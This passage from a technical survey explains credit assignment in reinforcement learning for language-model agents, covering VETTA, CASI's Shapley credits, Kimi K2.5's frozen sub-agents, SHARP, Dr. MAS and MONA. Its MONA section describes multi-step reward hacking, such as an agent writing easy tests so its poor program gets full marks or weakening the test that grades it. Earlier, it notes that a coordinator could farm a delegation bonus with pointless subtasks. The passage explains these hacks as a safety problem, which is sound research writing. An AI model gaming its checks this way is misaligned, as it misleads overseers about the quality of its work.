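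| Method | What receives its own advantage | Sokoban, sparse reward | Sokoban, dense reward | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole attempt | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | Action | 63.8% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| PPO across turns | Token | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | Turn | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | Turn and token | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

A likely reason for the disagreement is that turns contain different things in different tasks. A turn in a mathematics problem may contain pages of reasoning, and any line could contain an error, while a turn in Sokoban matters mostly for the move the agent finally makes.

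VETTA's critic has two outputs, one that predicts the future reward before each action and one that predicts it before each token. The algorithm runs GAE on both sequences and combines them as

A = A_turn + α × (A_token − average A_token in the same action).

Because the average is subtracted, the turn-level advantage alone sets an action's average credit, while the second term moves credit among that action's tokens. The weight α ranged from 0.25 to 3, depending on the task.

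With VETTA's settings, the second term depends only on the critic's predictions. For tokens, both γ and λ are 1, so A_token is the reward still to come minus the prediction before the token. The reward still to come is the same for all tokens in an action, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average. If the critic predicts 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 before four successive tokens, their adjustments are +0.2, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. The second token doubled the predicted chance of success, but it gets the same bonus as the first, which left the prediction unchanged. The actual outcome affects these adjustments only through what the critic has learned from it.

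Even so, the adjustment seems to help. On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 59.8% of the time with turn-level advantages alone, 67.4% with token-level advantages alone and 72.8% with VETTA's combination. Adding the two advantages without subtracting the average gave only 55.0%. All four versions trained the same two-output critic. When the critic learned only turn values, turn-level advantages alone reached 68.0%, which narrows VETTA's lead to about 5 points.

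The lead is smaller still with 7-billion-parameter models. VETTA scored 95.5% on ALFWorld, against 94.3% for Turn-PPO, and 76.0% on WebShop, against 75.2% for GiGPO and 74.8% for PPO across turns. Differences this small may be due to chance, because the error ranges come from sampling one trained model three times and don't include variation between training runs. The more robust result is that VETTA did well on all four benchmarks, while each single-level critic did poorly on at least one.

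### How an action's length affects its weight

Even when a critic gives two actions the right credit, the training loss can give the longer one too much weight. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much, Then Where* that a loss averaged over all tokens counts an action once for each of its tokens. In their example, a six-token action with a credit of 0.6 contributes 3.6, while a three-token action with a credit of 1.0 contributes only 3.0. Their method, FACTOR, averages within each action first, so each action contributes exactly its credit.

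The extra weight may not be a mistake. The log-probability of an action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the exact policy gradient also contains more terms for a longer action. Averaging within actions departs from that gradient, much as GRPO's original division by answer length does. More terms also don't necessarily mean a larger update, because tokens that the model was nearly certain to write contribute very little. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that FACTOR preserves an action's weight in the loss but not the size of its gradient.

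In experiments with FACTOR, the choice of average had a modest effect. FACTOR beat SERL, the method it builds on, with either kind of average, and averaging within actions widened the gap on ScienceWorld by 1.4 points. Removing credit from the critic had a larger effect, lowering success by 2.1 points on ALFWorld, 1.9 on WebShop and 3.5 on ScienceWorld.

In CompactionRL, by contrast, averaging within pieces lowered performance from 66.4% to 60.0%. A summary is much shorter than the stretch of work it describes, so this averaging gives each summary token far more weight than a token of ordinary work. The drop shows that giving equal weight to units of very different lengths can do more harm than weighting every token equally.

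### The case against critics

A full-size critic roughly doubles the memory that training needs, and it takes time to run and update. In Chen and colleagues' tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a critic with all 28 of the model's layers took up about a quarter of the time in each training step. VETTA keeps only the first two layers, which reduced the share to about 4% and gave higher success rates on both ALFWorld and WebShop. Much of the extra memory and time may therefore be avoidable, though predicting whether a long software project will succeed could require more than two layers.

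A new critic also misleads the agent at first. Bai and colleagues reproduced SAO with a 4-billion-parameter model but didn't pretrain the critic. They measured the critic's quality by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. When updates to the agent began, explained variance was about −3 on mathematics and −5 on mathematics with Python. A value of −5 means that the variance of the critic's errors was six times the variance of the outcomes.

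The critic passed zero within about 40 steps, but the agent took much longer to catch up.

| Lead of the critic method over GRPO | Step 100 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in a single answer | −9.9 points | −1.7 points |
| Mathematics with Python, several turns | −6.0 points | +1.4 points |

The pattern fits the idea that a critic helps most when there are several turns to tell apart, though a 1.4-point lead on 90 problems is small. Poor early predictions don't fully explain why training accuracy fell behind GRPO's on single-answer mathematics, because the gap appeared only after about step 50, when the explained variance was already positive.

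There are several ways to reduce the early damage. Hou and colleagues pretrain the critic on a large set of attempts and update it twice for each update of the agent. With only one critic update per agent update, accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 74.8% to 69.8%. Bai and colleagues start with GRPO on groups of eight attempts while training the critic to tell successes from failures. Once the critic passes two accuracy tests, training switches to single attempts and GAE. The final scores were 67.0% on single-answer mathematics, compared with 63.6% for GRPO, and 64.6% with Python, compared with 61.8% for GRPO.

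Better training cannot give the critic facts that are missing from the text it reads. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 0.6, and the agent runs a test on its code. Two times in three, the test passes and the prediction rises to 0.8. Otherwise, the test fails and the prediction falls to 0.2. At λ = 0, running the test gets a reward of +0.2 or −0.4, although it was equally sensible in both cases and the bug was either present or absent before the test ran. These rewards average zero, so the hidden fact adds only noise.

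A summary that omits a relevant fact can bias the credit assigned to actions. Suppose that in half of its attempts, an agent deletes a file it will need later, and its summary never mentions the file. It succeeds 30% of the time when it deletes the file and 90% when it keeps it. After a deletion, the critic predicts 0.3 before the summary and 0.6 afterward, because the summary doesn't show whether the file was deleted. At λ = 0, the summary gets +0.3 of credit for the omission, and a later action is penalized when the file turns out to be missing. CompactionRL largely avoids this error by ending each piece with the actual final reward instead of the critic's prediction from the new summary, but the summary's credit then includes all the random variation from the pieces that follow.

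## Several searches, one reward: CASI and Shapley values

A critic can divide a reward among successive actions because its prediction changes as each reply comes in. Some agents save time by sending several searches at once. No reply arrives between these searches, and the agent usually gets one score for their combined results.

Designers of search agents often avoid working out which search earned the score. The experiments in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) run only the first query in each call. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) gives a correct answer a bonus of 0.1 if the agent averaged more than two queries per step, whether or not the extra queries helped.

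*CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies search advertising at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. For each user request, a language model writes five search queries in one output, and each query retrieves candidate ads. The system merges the five lists, removes duplicates, ranks the ads and runs an auction for a limited number of places. Only the whole set of queries gets a score. The paper's method, "credit assignment via set intervention", treats each query as a separate action and works out its share of that score.

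### Three ways to credit a query

Let R(S) be the score the system would get from a group of queries S, with a score of 0 for no queries, and let A be the full set. There are three common ways to credit a query q:

- Solo credit is its score alone, R({q}).
- Leave-one-out credit is the loss from removing it, R(A) − R(A without q).
- The Shapley value, as before, averages what q adds over every order of joining. If q joins a group S, it adds R(S with q) − R(S).

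Suppose there is one place for an ad, and two queries find ads worth 10 and 9. The system shows the better ad, so the pair scores 10.

| Rule | Query that found the 10 | Query that found the 9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo credit | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Leave-one-out credit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

If the better query joins first, it adds 10 and the other adds nothing. If the other joins first, it adds 9 and the better one adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives the better query 5.5 and the other 4.5.

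Solo credit counts the single place twice. Leave-one-out credit is close to zero because each query is a backup for the other. If both ads were worth 10, neither query would get any. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, faced the same problem when training models to give several answers of which only the best counts. Leave-one-out credit then gives the best answer its lead over the second best and the others nothing, so a group with two correct answers provides no signal. They picked one correct answer at random and credited it with its reward minus the group's average. This gives a signal whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, but the estimate is no longer correct on average.

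Leave-one-out credit is a kind of difference reward, an older idea from research on teams of learning agents. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) describes an agent's difference reward as the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action. Here, the default action is sending no query. Any change in an agent's action that raises its difference reward also raises the team's reward, because the subtracted term does not depend on that action. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, difference rewards are also usually much easier to learn from than the team's reward, since they depend less on what the other agents do.

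Shapley values do not have the same guarantee. Suppose the first query again finds the ad worth 10. The second can find either an ad worth 9 that competes for the same place, for a total of 10, or an ad worth 4 that fills an empty second place, for a total of 14. Leave-one-out gives the second query a credit of 0 for finding the ad worth 9 and 4 for finding the ad worth 4, so the choice with the higher total gets more credit. The query's Shapley values are 4.5 and 4, so it gets more credit for finding the redundant ad.

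Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, describe the general trade-off. When each participant receives its leave-one-out credit, no participant can gain by unilaterally departing from the best joint arrangement. Computing each credit also takes only two evaluations of the group's value. Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to the total, but computing them often takes a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the size of the group.

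*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses leave-one-out credit for teams of language models, partly because it takes less computation than Shapley values. But the rule fails for the model that writes the final answer, because removing that model leaves no answer to score.

### What the cheaper rules leave out

Another way to calculate a query's Shapley value is by group size. With five queries, the calculation takes the average of what the query adds to groups of each size, from zero to four other queries. The Shapley value is the mean of these five averages. Solo credit is the average for the empty group, and leave-one-out credit is the average for the group of four. With two queries, solo and leave-one-out credit are the only averages, so the Shapley value is their mean, which gives (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 for one query and (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 for the other.

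Shapley values for three queries also need no extra scores. Removing one query leaves a pair, so the scores used for solo and leave-one-out credit already cover every group. With four queries, those scores leave out the pairs. Suppose one pair's score were 12 higher and all other scores stayed the same. Solo and leave-one-out credits would not change, because neither uses the score of a pair. But the Shapley values of the two queries in the pair would rise by 1 each, and those of the other two would fall by 1 each. Cheng and colleagues use this kind of change to prove that, with four or more queries, the scores used for solo and leave-one-out credit do not generally determine the Shapley values. With five queries, 20 of the 31 possible groups are pairs or triples, which neither rule uses.

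If a group's score is the sum of its queries' individual scores, a query contributes the same amount to every group. This would happen if the queries found different ads and there was room for all of them. The three rules then agree, so there is no need to score extra groups.

### From 31 scores to a training signal

CASI turns the scores into credit as follows:

1. The model writes five queries. The system runs each search once and stores the results.
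2. For each of the 31 groups, the algorithm merges the stored results and scores them with a fixed evaluator, which stands in for the auction because replaying the auction for every group would take too much computation.
3. It calculates each query's Shapley value and subtracts the average of the five, so that the centred credits sum to zero.
4. It divides them by the standard deviation of the centred credits across all the sets in the training group.
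5. It limits the size of each credit while keeping the sum at zero. The result is z.
6. It trains each query on

   A_query = A + β × z,

   where A is the shared advantage, based on the evaluator's score for the full set, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. The model's reasoning and formatting get A alone.

The method requires no new text or searches. For each set, a shared reward needs one evaluator score, each of the other rules needs 6, and CASI needs 31. With ten queries, CASI would need 1,023 scores. For larger sets, Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest averaging over a random sample of orders.

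The fifth step takes some care because clipping each credit separately can change their sum. In an early test, this clipping affected only 2.86% of the credits but changed the sum by as much as 15. The final version shifts all five credits by the same amount before clipping them. With a limit of 2, for example, clipping credits of 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1 gives a sum of −2. Adding 0.5 to each credit before clipping gives 2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which sum to zero.

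Because z sums to zero, the average advantage of the five queries is still A, and the adjustment only moves credit between them. Training therefore depends only on the differences between Shapley values, so it doesn't benefit from the values adding up to the total.

Keeping the shared advantage reduces the bias toward redundant ads. Suppose the model writes the sets worth 14 and 10 from the earlier example, with shared advantages of +1 and −1. In the better set, the Shapley values are 10 and 4, which become +3 and −3 after centring. In the other set, they become +0.5 and −0.5. The four centred values have a standard deviation of 2.15. If β is 1 and nothing needs clipping, the second query gets 1 − 1.39 = −0.39 when it fills the empty place and −1 − 0.23 = −1.23 when it finds the redundant ad. The useful query still gets the higher advantage, but training penalizes both, even though the useful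 one added 4 to the total.

*Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the phrases within one query. To limit computation, it scores only unbroken runs of phrases. For the phrases "blue", "midi" and "dress", it would score "blue midi" but not "blue dress". This can change the credit a phrase receives. If the query worked only with all three phrases, "midi" would get no credit, because measuring its contribution requires a score for "blue dress".

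Nath and colleagues' method then multiplies the shared advantage by each phrase's relative credit. When a query does worse than others in its group, the shared advantage is negative, so the most helpful phrase gets the largest penalty. CASI adds its adjustment instead, so the most helpful query in a poor set gets the smallest penalty. Even so, on a fashion search task, Nath and colleagues' method took about 400 steps to reach a level that GRPO only approached after more than 800.

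### How queries affect one another

To find out how often queries interact, Cheng and colleagues took 1,200 requests and replayed the auction at least three times for each of the 31 groups, for a total of 117,800 replays. They defined a pair's interaction as its joint score minus the two solo scores. In the example with ads worth 10 and 9, this is 10 − 10 − 9 = −9. Among 11,710 pairs, 64.4% had a negative interaction, 7.4% had a positive one and 28.2% had none. The joint score of most pairs therefore differs from the sum of the solo scores, usually because the queries overlap or compete.

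Adding a query can lower the total value. On 103 of the 330 requests where the full set of five queries earned nothing, a smaller group earned something. This can happen when the system chooses ads by something other than their value. For example, the most relevant ad might be worth 2 and take the only place from an ad worth 10. The query that found the more relevant ad would have a leave-one-out credit of −8. Cheng and colleagues prove that in a simplified system that always picks the most valuable ads, an extra query can't lower the total.

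The evaluator used in training captures only part of this. It predicts the correct sign for 92.25% of pair interactions, but credit depends on how much the score changes when one query joins a group. When the replays show a change, the evaluator's prediction matches its direction only 59.25% of the time. That figure includes queries joining an empty group, an easy case because the score can't fall below zero. When other queries are already present, the match rate is between 53% and 63%. More replays made the measured values less noisy but did not improve the match rate, so most of the error seems to come from the evaluator.

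Averaging many poor estimates can still give a useful result. The table gives the cosine similarity between each rule's credits and the Shapley values from the replays. The similarity is 1 when two lists of credits are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. The evaluator used in training ranks the ads once and filters the result, while the second evaluator repeats the ranking for each group.

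| Credit rule | Evaluator used in training | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.424 | 0.601 |
| Solo credit | 0.388 | 0.603 |
| Leave-one-out credit | 0.227 | 0.280 |

The test is biased towards CASI because the target is also a Shapley value, yet CASI's small lead over solo credit disappears with the second evaluator. Switching evaluators improves both rules by much more than switching from solo credit to Shapley values does. A developer might gain more from a better evaluator than from a better way of dividing its scores, if the extra ranking is practical. Leave-one-out credit does worst, probably because it relies entirely on comparisons with four other queries present, where the evaluator's accuracy is close to chance.

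### Results of training

Cheng and colleagues trained the same starting model in three ways, running each five times for 500 steps. They then replayed the auction with the models' queries for 1,000 new requests.

| Training | Value of the full set | Value of the top ad |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.32 | 11.25 |
| Shared reward | 43.30 | 11.15 |
| Shared reward with solo credit | 55.00 | 11.68 |
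| Shared reward with Shapley values (CASI) | 66.70 | 11.93 |

CASI's lead over solo credit is 11.70 (95% confidence interval 6.26 to 17.14), so it is unlikely to be due to variation between runs. But CASI improved on the starting model by only 6.38, and the other two methods made the model worse. Solo credit raised the value of the top ad but lowered that of the whole set, as one would expect if the model had learned to write queries that return the same few ads.

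The drop with the shared reward is harder to explain, because a shared reward gives, on average, the correct gradient for the evaluator's score. But the final test used the auction replay, so the model may have learned to exploit the evaluator's errors, or noise in the updates may have made it worse. The large gap between CASI and the shared reward may therefore partly reflect how a poor evaluator affects each method.

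A shared reward can work well for parallel queries. *R2QRec* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to recommend products by writing five queries, with one reward for the whole set. The reward depended on where the product the user chose appeared in the merged list. On film and television products, training raised a ranking score, which is higher when the chosen product is nearer the top, from 4.33% to 5.07%. The paper calculated the reward from the real merged list, not from an evaluator's estimate, and penalized the model for moving far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the score still rose to 4.67%.

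They also show why grading each query by its own results would not be enough. Suppose two queries both rank the right product second. If both put the same competitor first, the product comes second in the merged list, but if they put different competitors first and each ranks the other's competitor far down, the product comes first.

Xiaohongshu also tested the CASI-trained model on 10% of its traffic for seven days. Advertiser value, the main measure, was 3.51% higher than with the existing system, and spending on search ads was 5.08% higher. This is good evidence that the new model was an improvement, but it does not show that Shapley values were responsible, because the company did not test models trained with other credit rules on live traffic.

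The live test matters because the replays only roughly predict real results. Across 1,438 requests with a positive replay value, that value had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the value of ads served in the past. Past values for the same queries on different dates had an average correlation of 0.43, so even a good predictor might not do much better.

### When one query influences the next

CASI divides credit within a finished set of queries. But the model writes the queries in order, with the earlier ones in its context, so an early query can also matter by changing the later ones.

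Suppose the model starts with one of two queries, X or Y, and neither finds anything useful. After X, it writes queries worth 10 in total, and after Y, queries worth 6, so starting with X is better by 4. Yet solo credit, leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value are all 0 for both X and Y, because removing either from its finished set changes nothing. Only the shared advantage reflects the difference. A developer could measure the difference by rerunning the model after X and after Y, but this would require the extra text generation that CASI is designed to avoid.

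For the same reason, leave-one-out credit is not generally an unbiased training signal here. It uses the score of the other queries as a baseline, which must not depend on the query receiving credit. The last query meets this condition because the model had already written the other four, but the first may have influenced all the others. Accordingly, Cheng and colleagues do not claim that CASI's adjustment leaves the average update unchanged. Mahajan and colleagues avoid the problem because their models answer independently.

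A baseline can introduce bias even when the answers are independent. When only the best answer counts, each answer's credit depends on how far it beats the others. Subtracting the other answers' average credit from its own then introduces a bias, because their credits were calculated by comparison with this answer. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, remove the bias by recalculating the other credits as if this answer did not exist.

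Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026) also rely on independence in *SPIRAL*. Their model makes several separate attempts at a mathematics problem, then reads a group of them and writes a final answer. An attempt's credit is the average score of the sampled groups that contain it, minus the average for all sampled groups. They reject leave-one-out credit because an idea may be useful only in combination with another attempt. Their average update is correct, apart from its size, if the algorithm also samples the order in which the model reads the attempts. However, the model can't deliberately divide the work among separate attempts, as it can when it sees its earlier queries and chooses the next one to cover what they missed.

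## Training only the coordinator: Kimi K2.5's agent swarm

The queries in CASI only fetch results, so one model does all the learning. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, can hand parts of a task to sub-agents that work in parallel. Each sub-agent takes many actions, and a coordinator combines their results into one answer.

The model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), points out that some sub-agents can fail when the final answer is right and succeed when it is wrong. Suppose ten sub-agents each independently do their part correctly 95% of the time, and the answer is right only if all ten do. The answer is then wrong in 40% of attempts. In an average failed attempt, nearly nine of the ten sub-agents did their part correctly, so a shared penalty would fall mostly on good work. A shared reward can also go to bad work, for example when one sub-agent misreads a page and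 another happens to report the correct fact.

### Freezing the sub-agents

Moonshot's method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), avoids dividing the reward among agents:

1. At each stage, the coordinator either uses a tool itself or creates a group of sub-agents and writes a subtask for each.
2. The sub-agents are frozen copies of the model from earlier in training. They work in parallel, keep their own notes and return only the results that matter for the task.
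3. The coordinator treats these results as observations, like the reply from any other tool, and continues.
4. After the final answer, the algorithm updates only the coordinator. It leaves everything the sub-agents wrote out of the training objective.

Freezing the sub-agents makes them part of the environment, so their terms drop out of the policy gradient. The final reward then gives a correct estimate of how to improve the coordinator, given those sub-agents. Their mistakes still add noise to this estimate. In the example above, a coordinator that wrote ten perfect subtasks would fail 40% of the time.

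Freezing the subagents also doesn't divide credit among the coordinator's own actions. PARL gives all of them the same advantage, calculated as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation. If the coordinator writes nine clear subtasks and a vague one that ruins the answer, training makes all ten less likely.

To save computation, Moonshot first trains the coordinator with small sub-agents and later switches to larger ones. The value of delegating depends on how capable the sub-agents are, so a coordinator trained only with weak ones might delegate too little to strong ones. The second stage gives it a chance to adjust.

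### Rewards for parallel work

The coordinator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

| Term | What it rewards | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| r_parallel | Creating sub-agents | Serial collapse, in which the coordinator does everything itself |
| r_finish | The share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete | Spurious parallelism, in which it creates many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly |
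| r_perf | The quality of the final result | Parallel, completed work that does not solve the task |

Serial collapse resembles the trap in the guess-or-ask example. Suppose the coordinator succeeds 50% of the time when it works alone but only 40% when it delegates, because it has not yet learned to delegate well. Training only on the final result would teach it to stop delegating, so it would never get better at it. Any bonus above 0.1 for creating sub-agents makes delegating the better choice while the coordinator practises.

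The coordinator can hack the bonus by creating sub-agents with pointless subtasks. Rewarding completed subtasks weakens the incentive to do this, though the coordinator could still assign trivial subtasks that are sure to be completed.

Moonshot therefore gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that only the final result counts by the end of training. In the example, the coordinator will keep delegating if practice has raised its success rate when delegating above 50%, and otherwise it will tend to return to working alone. Neither bonus is a difference in potential, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same while the bonuses are in use. Phasing them out restores the original objective.

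Moonshot also limits the length of each attempt, measured in critical steps:

critical steps = Σ (coordinator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent), summed over the stages.

If the coordinator takes one step to create three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents take 53 in total. A fourth sub-agent with a 10-step job would not change the count. Splitting the 30-step job in half between two sub-agents would reduce the count to 16. This rewards dividing work in ways that save time, but does not penalize the total amount of work. According to Moonshot AI's user help page *Agent Swarm*, swarm tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks.

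The training tasks also favour delegation. Many involve searching numerous independent sources or reading long collections of documents, which one agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. The prompts do not tell the coordinator to work in parallel. During training, its accuracy and its use of parallel sub-agents both rose.

### The swarm and the single agent

The table compares Kimi K2.5 working alone with the same model running as a swarm.

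| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, difficult web research | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch, collecting many facts from many sources | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of large parallel tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm reached the same quality as the single agent 3 to 4.5 times as fast, and the time saving was largest at the highest quality level tested.

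These results compare ways of running the model, so they don't test the method of assigning credit. That would require a second swarm whose sub-agents also learned from the final reward.

Some of the swarm's advantage comes from more room for text, because the sub-agents' notes do not fill the coordinator's context. When the single agent could clear its history as its context filled, it scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, only 3.5 points below the swarm. The gain on Moonshot's own test is larger, but the company designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

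It is unclear whether the newest Kimi models still use frozen sub-agents. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, a help page for the version released in April 2026, states that only the coordinator improves through reinforcement learning. The current help page repeats this and adds that the swarm now runs on Kimi K3, but this is weak evidence about K3 because Moonshot may have kept the old wording. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post for that model, does not explain how the company trained sub-agents. Moonshot has since introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes as a further-trained version of K3.

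### Crediting each worker: SHARP

Moonshot chose freezing partly because credit among the agents is ambiguous. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tries to resolve the ambiguity so that every agent can learn. In its method, SHARP, a planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out with tools. A single model plays all the roles, with a different prompt for each. An agent's reward is a weighted sum of three parts: the final result, which is 1 or 0 for the whole team, the share of the agent's tool calls that were valid, and its marginal credit. For a worker m, the marginal credit is

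credit(m) = R(attempt) − R(attempt with m's work masked).

To compute the planner's marginal credit, the algorithm sets its workers' negative credits to zero, averages all the workers' credits, and multiplies the result by a constant. It then standardizes each agent's total reward against that agent's rewards in other attempts at the same question.

The formula computes leave-one-out credit, which the paper describes as an approximation to the Shapley value, but the two can differ a good deal. Suppose the answer requires a name, which only the first worker found, and a date, which the second and third workers both found. Masking the first worker's results makes the answer wrong, so that worker gets 1. Masking either of the other workers' results changes nothing, so they each get 0. The Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

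Masking also keeps the other agents' work fixed, which hides one worker's influence on the next. In the earlier question about the country with the code CV, suppose one worker finds that it is Cabo Verde, and the planner then sends another to find where Cabo Verde is. If the first worker's report is masked, the second report probably still contains enough for a correct answer. The first worker then gets no marginal credit, although the planner could not have written the second subtask without the first report.

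Despite these limits, SHARP scored highest on all four question sets in its main comparison. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. MATPO trains the planner and workers on a shared reward.

| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers, no training | 38.23 | 27.53 | 7.42 | 32.18 | 26.34 |
| Single agent, GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
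| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

SHARP's abstract reports a 14.05% improvement over multi-agent methods, but that average includes weaker systems. SHARP leads MATPO by 1.75 points, or about 6%, and more than half of that lead comes from MuSiQue.

A further test on MuSiQue removed parts of the marginal credit. Accuracy was 47.00% with no marginal credit, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% with credit for the workers only, and 50.76% with credit for both. The gain from crediting both is more than twice the sum of the separate gains. One plausible reason is that better subtasks help more when the workers can carry them out, just as a clarifying question helps more when the assistant uses the reply.

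The marginal credit is usually zero. After training with SHARP, masking a worker turned a right answer wrong in 12.96% of cases and a wrong answer right in 4.40%, compared with 11.03% and 5.48% before training. In the remaining 83% or so, masking didn't change whether the answer was right. The paper suggests that much of this work may be redundant, but leave-one-out credit is zero both for useless work and for a useful finding that another worker also made. For most workers, then, SHARP's signal about the outcome still comes from the shared reward.

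### A separate baseline for each agent: Dr. MAS

Moonshot's other reason for freezing the subagents was that training all the agents together can be unstable. *Dr. MAS* (2026) addresses this by changing only the normalization. It computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each agent instead of once for the whole team.

The choice of baseline matters when agents take part in different attempts. Suppose a team succeeds in five of eight attempts, for a mean reward of 0.625. The coordinator calls a checking agent only in the four that look difficult, and one of those succeeds. If the baseline is the team's mean, the checker's advantages are +0.375 once and −0.625 three times, so the update mostly discourages what the checker wrote. If the baseline is the checker's own mean of 0.25, the advantages are +0.75 once and −0.25 three times, which add up to zero.

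Over many attempts, both baselines tend to produce the same changes, but the team's mean makes the updates noisier. In this example, the four squared advantages sum to 1.31 with the team's mean and 0.75 with the checker's own mean.

In the paper's experiments, normalizing over the whole team made training unstable and improvement slow. Giving each agent its own mean or its own standard deviation made training smoother, and using both gave the most stable training and the best final performance.

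The paper also compares Dr. MAS with Stronger-MAS, another multi-agent method, on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B. When all agents shared one model, Dr. MAS scored 54.8% on AIME 2024, 39.4% on AIME 2025 and 59.3% on OlympiadBench, while Stronger-MAS scored 50.0%, 35.2% and 56.8%. When each agent had its own model, Dr. MAS scored higher on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, but Stronger-MAS scored higher on AIME 2024. The two methods differ in more than normalization, so the comparison between normalizations is better evidence for the mechanism.

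Dr. MAS does not determine which agent deserves the reward. A worker that did its part correctly in a failed attempt still gets a negative advantage.

### What frozen sub-agents cannot learn

Freezing the sub-agents avoids that mistaken penalty, but it also prevents them from learning what helps the team. Suppose delegating helps only when the sub-agent reports its sources for each fact, and the frozen sub-agent rarely does. The coordinator then learns to work alone, like the assistant that learns to guess because it seldom uses replies. If the sub-agent could learn from the joint result, it might start reporting them often enough to make delegating the better choice.

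The coordinator can make up for some of this by asking for sources in its instructions, but instructions can't give a sub-agent an ability that the frozen model lacks. A developer could periodically replace the sub-agents with newer copies, but any improvement would come from other training, not from the results of the sub-agents' work for the coordinator.

Rewarding each agent for its own success would also reduce the ambiguity, but an agent would then have little reason to send a message that helps only a teammate. *s³* (2026) trains communicating agents on a shared team reward and includes individual rewards as a comparison. Training on one of its tasks involved about 51,000 teams per method, so researchers still train whole teams at some scale.

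It is unknown how much freezing the sub-agents hurts performance in practice. SHARP's results show that training a whole team can help an 8-billion-parameter model, but its main experiments do not include a version with frozen workers. The loss is probably smaller when the sub-agents are already capable, as they were for Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. It is likely larger when the agents have to learn conventions for working together, such as what to put in a report, that they would have no reason to learn alone.

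## Keeping later rewards away from earlier actions: MONA

Moonshot doesn't train the sub-agents on the final reward, but it does train every action of the coordinator on it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, see a safety risk in training earlier actions on later rewards. An agent can learn to take early actions that lead to a score it doesn't deserve, such as weakening the test that will grade its work. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains each action without using the rewards that follow it.

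### Hacks that take more than one step

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step when an undesired strategy earns a high return and at least two of its steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and its score is the share of its own tests that the program passes. A poor program fails thorough tests, and easy tests earn little by themselves, but a poor program with easy tests gets full marks.

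These two actions depend on each other the way asking a question and using the reply do. Crediting an early action with the later result helps an agent learn harmful combinations of actions as readily as useful ones. Checking each step separately may not reveal a harmful combination, because every easy test can be correct.

Farquhar and colleagues expect such hacks to become harder to detect as agents take on longer tasks. Longer tasks have more possible sequences of actions to consider, and early actions can interfere with later checks or lead to situations that people have never seen.

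### A forecast in place of later rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step t to raise the average of

r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

which includes all later rewards. MONA trains it to raise only

r_t + approval_t,

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a fixed rule. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only as far as the overseer's forecasts reward it for doing so.

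MONA collects whole attempts as usual, cuts them into single actions, adds the approval to each action's reward, and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update. By design, it ignores the rewards that come after each action, which changes the training objective.

In the guess-or-ask example, ordinary training discourages asking if the assistant uses only one reply in ten. Suppose the overseer would always use the reply and therefore forecasts a 90% chance of success after a question. MONA then encourages asking, because 0.9 is higher than the 0.4 for guessing. It trains the use of replies separately, with an immediate reward of 0.9 for using a reply and 0.3 for ignoring it, so the assistant can learn both skills. But if the assistant never learned to use replies, MONA would keep encouraging questions that lowered its success rate, because the results would not correct the overseer's forecast.

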